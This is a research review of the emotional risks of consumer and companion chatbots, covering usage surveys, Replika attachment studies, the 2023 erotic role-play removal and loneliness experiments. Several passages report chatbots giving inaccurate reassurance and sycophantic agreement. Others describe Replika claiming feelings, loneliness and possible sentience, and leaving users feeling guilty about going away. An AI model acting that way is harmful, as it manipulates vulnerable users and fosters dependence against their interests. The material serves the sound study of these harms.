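# Risks of consumer chatbots for emotional wellbeing: the safety concerns of the 2023 psychology literature

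## Chatbots as emotional support and the research of 2023

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created the first well-known one, ELIZA, in 1966. It picked key words out of a user's message and turned them into open-ended questions. Some people found talking to it comforting, and Weizenbaum later argued against using chatbots to treat mental disorders. For decades afterwards, most chatbots still ran on hand-written rules.

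That changed in November 2022, when the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which composes its own replies. It reached 100 million users within two months, according to *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, and some of those users brought it their worries. Around 2023, consumer psychologists and clinicians named four main dangers for people who turn to chatbots for comfort:

- **Emotional dependence:** a user becomes so attached to a chatbot that they keep returning to it even though the attachment distresses or harms them.
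- **Manipulation:** a chatbot works on a user's emotions or weaknesses to serve someone else's ends, such as those of the company that sells it.
- **Inaccurate reassurance:** a chatbot comforts a user on the strength of a wrong judgment, for example by treating a serious danger as a minor one.
- **Reliance on voluntary safety measures:** users' protection depends on safeguards that companies choose to adopt, and can weaken or drop without breaking a law.

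### Kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are built for any task, and some people also use them for emotional support. Companion apps are sold as a friend, partner or confidant. The best studied is Luka's Replika, in which the user talks to a single character that adapts to them over time. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) also distinguishes character platforms such as Character.AI, where users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Most creators are amateurs, so the characters behave inconsistently. Purpose-built therapy chatbots, such as Woebot, Wysa and Therabot, are designed and tested to deliver a psychological treatment.

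In practice, the categories overlap. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* lists Replika alongside Woebot as a product marketed for mental health support, and Scholich cites research in which people used a companion chatbot as a therapist. Still, we can infer little about one kind of chatbot from evidence about another. A randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, found fewer symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders after four weeks. But Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* that nobody has adequately validated general-purpose chatbots for this use.

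In their own survey, most people who sought support from chatbots used general-purpose ones. Of 276 members of the Belgian public who used chatbots for their mental health, 239 used ChatGPT and seven used Replika. Among 73 students, 70 used ChatGPT, 19 used Snapchat's My AI chatbot, and none used Replika. The team recruited people by asking for users of chatbots for mental health support, so someone who thinks of Replika as a girlfriend may not have come forward. Even so, much of the early research on attachment looked at Replika, while most people who want support seem to use ChatGPT.

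### How a chatbot produces a reply

Early therapy chatbots ran on scripts. Woebot's software analyzed the tone and content of what a user typed, then followed rules to choose a pre-written reply. Clinicians had approved every reply in advance, as a Scientific American article on Woebot and Wysa explained. The conversation could feel stiff, but the program's worst possible error was choosing the wrong approved reply.

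ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, which have no such stock. A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes each reply by predicting likely next words. Roughly, it works like this:

1. Developers train the model on a huge body of text. The model predicts how each passage continues, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers (there are billions of them) to make the predictions better.
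2. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good conversation, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text.
3. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, usually along with instructions from the company that the user does not see.
4. The model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. After "I'm sorry you're going", the word "through" gets a high probability and "purple" gets almost none.
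5. The software picks one of the likely fragments, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and goes back to step 4 until the reply is finished.

Many recent models write out a stretch of reasoning before they answer, but they produce the reasoning in the same way.

In this loop, the chatbot generates each reply after the user writes, based on what both sides wrote earlier in the conversation, rather than looking up an approved answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten fragments. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still be too many for any team of clinicians to read. Because chance also affects the replies, a message that drew a good reply in testing may draw a worse one the next day. Developers can make bad replies less likely by testing samples of conversations, training the model away from bad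 replies and filtering its output, but these steps fall far short of approving every line.

Therapy chatbots have been moving in the same direction because scripts have drawbacks. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* describes scripted chatbots as limited in understanding and flexibility, which often keeps users from forming a working bond with them. Woebot Health has named unexpected model outputs as a risk and stressed that it writes its content with clinical experts. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the 2025 closure of the company's app, Woebot, to regulatory uncertainty and a wider preference for more adaptive systems. It also notes that Wysa now combines generated text with a rule-based framework. Users can therefore no longer assume that a clinician has seen every sentence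 a purpose-built chatbot sends.

### How many people use chatbots for support

In November 2025, psychologists at Tel-Hai University surveyed 584 Israelis aged 18 to 70 who had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar system in the past year. At some point, 29.3% had asked such a system for emotional support, advice on coping or help with their mental health. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47%. The figures appear in NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026), a Russian-language news report. In it, the study's co-author Dorit Hadar-Shoval says that the tools are instantly available and nonjudgmental, but that their makers did not create them to do the work of mental health specialists.

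According to the abstract of the study's preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, distress was the main predictor of use. People who feel anxious about their relationships also turned to AI more often, but mostly because they were more distressed. People who tend to avoid closeness used it less, even when they were struggling. The survey counted a single conversation the same as a daily habit and did not measure whether the conversations helped or hurt.

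Younger people have attracted the most attention. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, also in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people. An earlier national survey by an overlapping team had put the figure at about one in eight, according to Brown University School of Public Health (2025). In the newer survey, 42.8% of those who had sought advice did so at least monthly, and 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful. These ratings reflect how helpful the advice felt, and users could also rate inaccurate reassurance highly.

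Most of these users, 63.3%, had told nobody. Of the 73 Belgian students, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of those 42 had not told their therapist about the chatbot. If this pattern holds more widely, clinicians will often not know what advice their patients are getting.

Estimates for adults vary widely because researchers survey different groups and ask different questions. Bernaerts and colleagues cite one US survey in which 24% of adults had used a language model for mental health support, and another in which 35% used AI tools for it at least once a week. These figures are not comparable, since weekly use cannot be more common than any use. In a further survey of people with an ongoing psychological condition, the figure was nearly 49%.

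Many people may use chatbots for emotional support without doing so often. About two-thirds of the Belgian students who used chatbots this way did so rarely, none did so daily, and about four in five said their conversations usually lasted 15 minutes or less. An analysis of roughly a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, which Bernaerts and colleagues also cite, classed only 1.9% as about relationships and personal reflection. This is compatible with the surveys, since someone who uses a chatbot for work every day and confides in it once a month counts as using it for support but adds very little to the share of conversations about personal matters.

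### The research of around 2023

The early research came from several fields, each with its own methods and vocabulary. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers this research most fully and describes most of the studies below. This account does not cover one relevant article, "Chatbots and mental health" (De Freitas, Uğuralp, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Puntoni, *Journal of Consumer Psychology*, 2023).

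Marketing researchers Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users, who said they had bonded with the chatbot because they were in distress, lacked company and found it empathetic. Interviews can bring out reasons that researchers would not have thought to ask about, but a sample of 14 is too small to show how common an experience is. Xie and other colleagues linked problematic use of Replika to loneliness, trust in the chatbot and treating it as a person.

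Questionnaires reach more people and can show that two things go together, but a questionnaire that people fill in only once cannot show which came first. Lonely people may seek out Replika, heavy use of Replika may replace time with friends and make people lonelier, or shyness may lead to both loneliness and heavy use. uOttawa gave the same caution about its own study of young people who use AI for emotional support, because the data could not show whether distress leads them to use AI or AI makes their distress worse. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to follow people over time or randomly assign some of them to use a chatbot.

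Other researchers read users' online posts. Laestadius and colleagues found signs of emotional dependence among Replika users this way. Such posts are useful because nobody prompted them and because they can describe harms that no ethics committee would let a researcher cause deliberately. But people who write about an app on a forum are probably not typical of its users, and researchers usually cannot check what the chatbot wrote.

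Psychologists and physicians mostly ran vignette studies, in which they gave a chatbot a written case or scripted messages and scored the replies. In 2023, Levkovich and Elyoseph used this method to test how ChatGPT judged suicide risk. The same year, An and colleagues asked 14 popular chatbots questions about negative body image and found that the quality of the answers varied widely.

Scholich's later study is a good example of how the method works. The research team wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each and sent them to chatbots in May 2024. Seventeen licensed therapists answered the same messages. Raters then counted the techniques in each set of replies:

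| Average per set of replies | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to say more about something specific | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

The chatbots offered more than twice as many suggestions and asked about half as many questions. They also reassured far more often. This is consistent with the worry about inaccurate reassurance, but the count does not measure whether any reassurance was wrong.

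A vignette study gives every participant the same messages, which allows a fair comparison between chatbots, or between chatbots and professionals, but it can't show how the replies affect a user. In Scholich's scenarios, the next message stayed the same whether the previous reply would have upset or calmed a real person. Diel and colleagues add that testers typically open a fresh chat, whereas real users have a long chat history that can change the replies, and that the quality of replies declines as a conversation goes on.

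Much of the rest was clinical commentary. In 2023 Blease and Torous warned that chatbots could give inappropriate or inconsistent answers because their training text is not exclusively medical. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon described a "therapeutic misconception", in which simulated empathy leads users to overestimate what a chatbot can do for them, and worried that companies could use what people confide for targeted marketing. De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar suggested that a chatbot's advice could conflict with a therapist's and damage trust between therapist and patient. Commentators can describe a danger and how it might arise well before anyone has data, but estimating how often it occurs requires data.

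### How much of this researchers have tested

Diel and colleagues published their scoping review in August 2026. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied and how, without pooling the results into a single estimate. The team searched five databases in September 2025 and ran a supplementary search in early November. They found 3,137 articles and included 119, which they sorted into 32 conceptual papers, 29 on the use of chatbots for mental health support, 36 on dependence, 15 on handing mental work over to chatbots and seven on delusions.

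Of the 32 conceptual papers, 13 mention privacy and 12 mention hallucination, the production of false information by a model. Nine mention sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of truth or safety. Nine mention emotional dependence and five mention manipulation. Only one discusses the lack of regulation and quality control, the closest topic on the list to the concern about voluntary safety measures. How often papers mention a danger does not necessarily reflect how common or serious it is. The counts also understate the interest in dependence, which has its own group of 36 papers.

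The empirical work relies heavily on weaker study designs. Among the 29 papers on mental health support, 18 are vignette studies and only two examine conversations between patients and chatbots. Among the 36 on dependence, 19 measure people once and look for correlations, while one follows them over time and one is an experiment. Many of the questionnaires adapt scales meant for smartphone or internet addiction, and some don't distinguish needing a chatbot for company from needing it for homework. Nobody has checked the questionnaire results against a clinical diagnosis.

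The review concludes that chatbots can give inappropriate or harmful replies, but that whether those replies harm users is largely untested. A user might follow bad advice, or might recognize it as bad and close the app. Some people in interviews and forum posts describe replies that hurt them, but the only survey among the studies on mental health support suggests that regular users seldom encounter harmful content. Diel and colleagues find the strongest evidence for a different harm, which is that people do worse at mental tasks after handing them over to a chatbot.

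The review left out research on benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It covers only work in English, includes preprints and does not grade the quality of the studies. The raters agreed only moderately on which papers to include, mainly because they differed over how much a paper had to focus on harm. The review also reports finding no randomized controlled trials, although its section on dependence describes one with 981 participants. Models also keep changing, and OpenAI has long since superseded the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT that Levkovich and Elyoseph compared in their 2023 vignette study.

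## How emotional dependence on a chatbot forms

The idea of emotional dependence comes from research on couples. An emotionally dependent person clings to a partner even after coming to see the relationship as bad for them. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, applied the idea to chatbots after reading Replika users' Reddit posts about their mental health.

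By this definition, neither frequent use nor affection amounts to dependence. Someone can talk to a chatbot every evening and grow fond of it without being worse off. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance, overreliance and harm. Reliance means turning to a chatbot for emotional support. It becomes overreliance when it turns compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgment. Harm is any damage to the user that results, and overreliance does not always cause it.

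Emotional dependence also differs from ordinary overuse of technology, although both involve continued use despite harm and tend to occur in the same people. Some Replika users worried that the chatbot would be lonely when they put the phone down, which people don't worry about with a social media feed. Laestadius and colleagues call it role-taking when users act on needs they believe the chatbot has. They argue that help for these users should look more like help for someone in an unhealthy relationship than like treatment for internet addiction. A daily time limit, for example, would reduce the hours of use but wouldn't relieve users' guilt about leaving the chatbot, and might make the guilt worse.

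### Attachment theory

Most explanations of why people bond with chatbots start from attachment theory, which John Bowlby developed to explain the bond between children and their parents. A child watches for threats and keeps track of where the parent is. If the child cannot handle a threat and the parent is not close by, the child becomes anxious and calls, pleads or clings until the parent responds. The anxiety then fades and the child goes back to playing. Over time the child forms expectations of how reliably the parent will respond and adjusts its behavior to fit them.

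Later researchers extended the theory to adults, whose main attachments shift from parents to friends and then to romantic partners. Adults also look after the people they are attached to, which small children mostly do not. In 2022, Xie and Pentina, in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, looked for the theory's main features in their interviews with 14 Replika users:

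| Feature | In a child | Among Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping close | Follows the parent or calls for them | Kept the app open while working, or talked to it before sleep |
| Safe haven | Runs to the parent when frightened | Opened the app when anxious, bored or lonely |
| Secure base | Explores while the parent is near | Felt encouraged to be more open with friends |
| Separation distress | Gets upset when the parent leaves | Expected to be "really sad" if they had to stop |

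Nine of the 14 users said they felt some attachment, and four of the nine described themselves as deeply attached or even addicted. How much someone had used the app was a poor predictor of attachment. One man had built up two Replikas to high experience levels but felt no connection to either because they were "merely programs". Another user said the time he spent with his chatbot was damaging the rest of his life.

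Attachment theory fits these interviews fairly well, but Xie and Pentina chose it after reading them and then went back to look for its elements, so the fit is weak evidence for the theory. The evidence for a secure base is thin, and the evidence for separation distress is mostly guesses about how a user would feel. The chatbot's constant availability probably matters too. A child has to work to get a parent's attention and sometimes fails, whereas a Replika user can get a reply within seconds at any hour, so seeking comfort takes almost no effort and can easily become a habit.

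Some attachment researchers think that people rank their attachment figures, so that when one moves up, another moves down. Xie and Pentina infer from this that a chatbot could displace a spouse or a friend, and they worry most about teenagers. Their interviews don't establish that this happens. One man talked to his Replika at lunchtime because he and his wife worked opposite shifts, so he seems to have used it because she was unavailable, rather than to replace her.

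### From comfort to dependence

Laestadius and colleagues give the fullest account of how attachment turns into dependence. In April 2021 they searched Reddit's Replika forum for posts containing words about mental health, such as "depressed", "therapist", "lonely" and "suicidal". After excluding 154 posts unrelated to mental health, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021. They labeled the experiences in each post and built an explanation from the labels, a method known as grounded theory. Most posts describe a single moment, so the team pieced together the steps toward dependence from many users' posts and did not follow any one user through all of them.

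Many users wrote that they had come to Replika because they were lonely, anxious, depressed or suicidal, and some had nobody else to turn to. Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (2026), explain the effect of this with power-dependence theory, which holds that the fewer alternatives a person has to a source of support, the more they depend on it. An app that is a diversion for someone with close friends can therefore be a necessity for someone without any. The theory also implies that dependence should ease when other support appears. One of Xie and Pentina's interviewees did become indifferent and even rude to his Replika once pandemic restrictions relaxed and he could see people again.

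Many users start using a chatbot out of curiosity rather than need. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of 59 Replika users in which about half had downloaded the app out of curiosity or an interest in technology. Only 24% were looking for support with loneliness.

Several suicidal users wrote that talking to Replika had helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". Another described role-playing a hike and a dinner with Replika, which made them feel valued in a life they otherwise found miserable. Few credited the app's mental health exercises. The company helped them, as did the sense that Replika listened and did not judge.

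This relief is a real benefit, but it also gives people a reason to come back, which can lead to dependence. Laestadius and colleagues doubt that developers can easily keep the benefit and remove the risk, since both seem to come from how closely Replika imitates a caring person. They point to Mitsuku, an older and more predictable chatbot that users failed to befriend, which seems to offer less benefit and pose less risk.

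At the time, Replika's messages made it seem to have feelings. They included stories about its family, past relationships and health. It described itself as "real" and "alive", and when a user asked whether it was sentient, it could answer "I might be". Some users forgot that they were talking to a program, and others sincerely asked the forum whether Replika was conscious.

But users did not have to believe this to become attached. One wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found the same tension, which it called "bounded personhood," among people who used Replika or ChatGPT as a companion. They formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities. Such users already know they are talking to an AI, so a notice to that effect may do little to weaken their attachment.

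Seeing a chatbot as humanlike seems to encourage attachment to it. In *It's her! Investigating relationship development with social AI chatbots*, a survey of 598 chatbot users from 64 countries, this perception strongly predicted attachment. Attachment could also make a chatbot seem more humanlike, as tends to happen with things people grow attached to.

**Role-taking.** Replika often told users that it had been lonely and had missed them. Many liked this because it made them feel wanted. One wrote that they and their Replika helped each other "get through the day". Some users then began to respond to the chatbot's apparent needs. Xie and Pentina's interviewees comforted it when it apologized for a mistake and cheered it up when it "felt" sad, although they knew it was a program.

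Looking after a human partner can strengthen the relationship and feel rewarding. Smith and colleagues argue that users get little of this from a chatbot because it has no tangible needs for them to meet. But a user who feels responsible for its supposed needs can still worry about them.

Some Replika users felt guilty about neglecting or leaving their chatbot. One, who feared becoming "addicted", felt guilty about not talking to their Replika enough and pictured her sitting by the phone, waiting. Others hesitated to delete the app because it felt like causing a death. One user deleted it after their Replika "began to cry", then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt. Several worried that their own low moods had affected the chatbot, since they believed it mirrored whatever they wrote. One of them felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika but could not delete it because it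 was their best friend. Replika's messages could produce this guilt whether or not anyone at Luka, its developer, intended it, but deliberately using guilt to keep users from leaving is manipulation.

**Continued use despite distress.** By this stage, the relationship brings distress as well as comfort. Users called their Replikas "clingy" and "toxic", and some compared them to an abusive partner. One man felt that his Replika had cheated on him and took a break from it, but he missed his "virtual girlfriend" and felt lonely and sad. Another user was close to self-harm and kept asking Replika for help because there were no "real people" to talk to, even though its replies were making things worse. A casual user would probably have closed the app, but the lack of alternatives that brought these people to Replika also makes it hard for them to leave.

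Many people never become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. One of Xie and Pentina's interviewees realized that a chatbot could not replace relationships with people and distanced herself from it. Another decided against any intimacy with his Replika after reading about users who were heartbroken when their Replikas claimed to have cheated on them.

### What the Reddit posts can tell us

Of the 582 posts, 218 described negative or potentially harmful experiences and 144 described positive ones. Some posts described both, and at least 220 described neither. The negative posts make up 37% of the total, but this can't be read as the share of users who had a bad experience.

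- The team selected posts by keyword. A contented user who wrote about a funny conversation and never mentioned mental health was not in the sample.
- People post when they have something to report. After major software updates, for instance, the number of distraught posts rose.
- The forum had 36,800 members in late 2021, and Replika had more than 10 million users in 2022. The 500 usernames are a tiny fraction of either.
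- Harm can also go missing. Some people never post about what happened to them, and others use slang that the keywords would not catch.

To estimate a rate, researchers would need a representative sample of users, including those who never post. The 582 posts are better evidence that this kind of dependence exists and of how users experience it. The harm users described was often severe.

The posts are also relevant to the worry that chatbots make people lonely. Lonely users mostly said they had been lonely before they found Replika, and some thought it had improved their social skills. These posts are not good evidence that Replika had isolated people who were doing fine. But people can be wrong about the causes of their own loneliness, and those who were already lonely could still have become lonelier.

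### What surveys of users add

Forum posts suggest how dependence might form, and surveys can test whether the suspected factors are correlated in larger groups. In *Friend, mentor, lover*, Xie, Pentina and Hancock (2023) interviewed active Replika users, built a model from the interviews and tested it on survey data from current users. In the model, loneliness, trust and treating the chatbot as a person increase engagement, which helps a relationship develop and can also lead to psychological dependence. Engagement deepens the relationship more among users who are more attached to the chatbot.

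This matches the forum accounts fairly closely, although the causal directions come more from the theory than from the data. A survey of current users also leaves out everyone who tried Replika and quit, who would be the most useful comparison group for those who became dependent.

Later in 2023, Marriott and Pitardi reported more mixed results in *One is the loneliest number… Two can be as bad as one*. They read 321 posts from Reddit's Replika forum, interviewed 21 users and then surveyed 572 Americans who had used what they call AI friendship apps. They asked respondents about the wellbeing they felt they gained from the app and about "addiction" to it. The table gives standardized coefficients. For example, users who scored one standard deviation higher on fear of judgment scored, on average, 0.456 standard deviations higher on addiction, with the other factors held constant. "None" means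 the link was not statistically significant.

| Factor | Link with wellbeing | Link with addiction |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of judgment | None | 0.456 |
| Wellbeing gained from the app | Not applicable | 0.191 |
| Belief that the AI can think and feel | None | 0.183 |
| Loneliness | None | 0.108 |
| Strength of the relationship | 0.719 | None |
| Agreeableness of the AI | None | None |
| Constant availability | None | −0.130 |
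| Warmth of the AI | None | −0.176 |

(The paper also gives the loneliness figure as 0.181 in its text, without explaining the difference.)

Three of these results fit the step-by-step account. Lonelier users scored higher on addiction, as did those who thought the AI could feel. The relationship had no significant direct link with addiction, but it was associated with greater wellbeing, which was associated with more addiction. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect link of about 0.14. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if people become dependent partly because the app makes them feel better.

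Fear of judgment has the largest coefficient. Marriott and Pitardi interpret this to mean that people overuse the app because it offers a refuge from being judged, and their interviewees describe it that way. But the sample question they give for this factor is "I worry about how my AI friend evaluates me", and someone who agrees with that cares about the chatbot's opinion of them, which is closer to role-taking than to finding a refuge. So the result may support the idea that dependence resembles a human relationship, though for a different reason from the one in the paper.

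The negative links are the most surprising result, because critics often blame constant availability for dependence. Marriott and Pitardi suggest that people who know they will get a reply have less need to keep checking. That may be true, but their sample question for availability is about receiving information quickly, which is not quite the same as having a companion at any hour. The sample also mixes products. Only 38.5% mainly used Replika, while about one in six used the therapy chatbots Woebot or Wysa. The survey also measured everything only once, so none of its coefficients establishes a cause.

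Marriott and Pitardi also summarize a 2023 study by Pentina and colleagues, based on interviews and a survey with 202 Replika users in total. Users who came to the app mainly for social reasons were more likely to become attached, and a chatbot that seemed humanlike and authentic encouraged the relationship.

### How common dependence is

Estimates of how many users are dependent vary with the questionnaire. In *Impact of media dependence*, 428 Replika users averaged 3.29 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. The paper calls this moderate and concludes that most users balance the app with real life reasonably well, which is a fairly generous reading of an average above the midpoint. The standard deviation was 1.06, so a sizeable minority probably scored much higher. Diel and colleagues cite another survey of 1,000 companion chatbot users, in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. Neither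 figure is a diagnosis, and "light" dependence may include people who simply like the app.

Chat histories avoid some of the problems with self-report. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed 114 histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding purely role-played stories. Annotators looked for signs of overreliance, such as trouble disengaging or deferring important judgments to the chatbot. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Observable harm appeared in 10.5% of the histories (about 12).

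The gap between 63.2% and 10.5% is a good reason not to treat every sign of overreliance as damage, but both figures are uncertain. A history counted if it contained even one sign, which probably makes overreliance look more common than it is. A user who lost sleep or stopped seeing friends might never mention it to the chatbot, so the histories would miss some harm. Dependence also takes time to develop, and half of the histories with usable timestamps covered no more than two or three hours. People willing to share their private chats may also be unusual.

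### When the company changes the product

People can also suffer when a company changes or removes a chatbot, even if they were not dependent on it, just as someone who loses a good friend grieves even though the friendship was healthy.

In the forum posts that Laestadius and colleagues read, users said that Luka moved many of Replika's free features into a paid subscription called Pro in late 2020. Some who could not afford it wrote that they had lost a friend or partner, and a few mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. One wrote that they had cried themselves to sleep after losing the only friend who would not leave them. Others accused the developers of "lobotomizing" their companions. Software updates also caused distress, partly because users could mistake a technical change for a personal one. One user, unaware of an update, concluded that "even their Replika" hated them, and was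 relieved to learn the real reason from the forum.

A larger disruption began on February 3, 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, then removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users worldwide without warning. A Replika that had flirted with its user the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and the moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to the earlier version.

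De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used this episode to study what they call identity discontinuity, the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. They compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
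| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Negative posts rose from about a quarter of the total to 38%. The team found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal was probably responsible. The depth of the distress is harder to judge. A program sorted the posts by emotion, but when two of the researchers checked 100 that it had classed as sad, only 65 clearly were. In 60 of the 100, users linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to losing it altogether. The mental health figures are based on a search for phrases such as "I feel alone", which found fewer than one post in 150 even after the change. The removal clearly upset many people and seems to have badly hurt some of them, but these data don't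 show how many became ill.

Users' attachment to Replika may explain why losing a feature hurt so much. In a separate survey, 101 users said they felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close family member. Another 120 imagined losing various things forever. They expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing a favorite app or car, but they expected to mourn it more. On a 100-point mourning scale, Replika scored 64, a favorite game character 55 and a pet 75. Both samples came from Replika's online communities, and the app's chief executive helped recruit the second, so they probably overrepresent devoted users.

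Two experiments tested the explanation more directly, with users of various companion apps. In the first, 320 people read about an imaginary update. Those who read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them scored 51 out of 100 on mourning, compared with 8 for those who read that nothing had changed. The score was 39 among those who read about the cold update but also that the company had offered to restore the old version. Luka's decision to let people go back probably helped, but in the experiment such an offer removed only part of the mourning.

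In the second experiment, 302 people considered hypothetical updates that improved the app. Better language skills raised mourning only a little, from 14 to 21, but it rose to 40 when the improved companion could also talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with more than 600 of them. Participants agreed that this version was more capable, so they were mourning what the upgrade meant for the relationship. Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the results are good evidence that the updates caused these differences, but only in how people expect to feel. The experiments did not measure anyone's mental health after a real loss.

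Replika is one case, and the companion app Soulmate is another. When Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose AI companion had changed or disappeared. Updates, content filters and shutdowns often coincided with depressive symptoms, isolation and grief. None of the 14 studies was a randomized experiment and seven were purely qualitative, so the review is more useful for describing these reactions than for measuring them. It also excluded studies of general assistants, so it does not test whether people who confide in ChatGPT react the same way when OpenAI replaces a model they are used to, though that is plausible.

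These losses may be harder to get over for two reasons. After an update, the companion keeps its name and face but behaves differently, so the user has no clear moment to say goodbye. Friends or relatives also may not see the loss of a chatbot as something to grieve, which leaves the user to cope alone. Some people save their old conversations and try to rebuild the companion on another platform, while others stop talking to chatbots altogether.

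## Effects on loneliness and wellbeing

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling of having less social contact, or less satisfying contact, than one wants. A chatbot could relieve loneliness at first but deepen it over time, much as skipping a party calms a shy person that night but leaves them with fewer friends later. A 15-minute experiment and a year-long study could therefore reach opposite results and both be correct. The evidence for short-term relief is much better than for any long-term effect, mainly because researchers can easily assign people at random to a short chat but not to a year of companionship.

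### Short-term relief

The best evidence of a benefit comes from four experiments that De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In the first, which ran in April 2023, paid online participants spent 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some chatted with "Jessie", an AI companion the team had built on a version of GPT-3. Others chatted with the same program but were told it was a person, chatted with another participant, used YouTube, or sat alone with their thoughts. Before and after the activity, everyone answered the same short loneliness questionnaire, scored here from 0 to 100.

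| Activity | People analyzed | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 |

The effect size is the change in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning less loneliness. By the usual conventions, 0.25 is small.

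The chatbot did about as well as a conversation with another person, but that person was a stranger from the same pool of online workers, so the experiment didn't compare a chatbot with a friend. The groups were also small, and the drop after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance, so the chatbot's advantage over YouTube is less certain than its advantage over doing nothing. The top row needs particular caution because it includes only the 37% of that group who believed they were talking to a person. The team also excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. Most of them had failed one confusing question, and the results held when the team included them.

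A later experiment, with 1,381 people, looked at why the chatbot helped. All three of its chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed mainly in their instructions. The first was a caring companion, the second a formal assistant that showed no emotion, and the third would help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Average loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and rose by 0.5 with the third chatbot. On a 100-point measure of feeling heard, the companion scored 71, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. Feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than the chatbot's perceived competence did. (The assistant was deliberately colder than ordinary ChatGPT, so 2.1 points is probably a poor estimate of what people get from confiding in ChatGPT.)

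In the last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 713 people about their loneliness only after the chat, which avoided an earlier question that might have prompted them to report an improvement. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used the limited chatbot, an effect size of 0.40. Participants could still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

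The team also tested whether the relief lasts. For a week, 314 people chatted with the companion for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only answered the questionnaire. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the chats and 30.7 after them. The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant on the following days, so the relief did not disappear as the novelty wore off.

The relief from each chat does not seem to have accumulated over the week. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups at about the same rate, whereas we would expect it to fall faster in the chatbot group if each chat had left people a little less lonely the next day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins themselves may have felt supportive. More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the control group (23% against 14%), though analyses that allowed for this gave similar results. The experiment is good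 evidence that a chatbot can provide the same small relief seven days in a row, but not that using one for a week makes a person less lonely in general.

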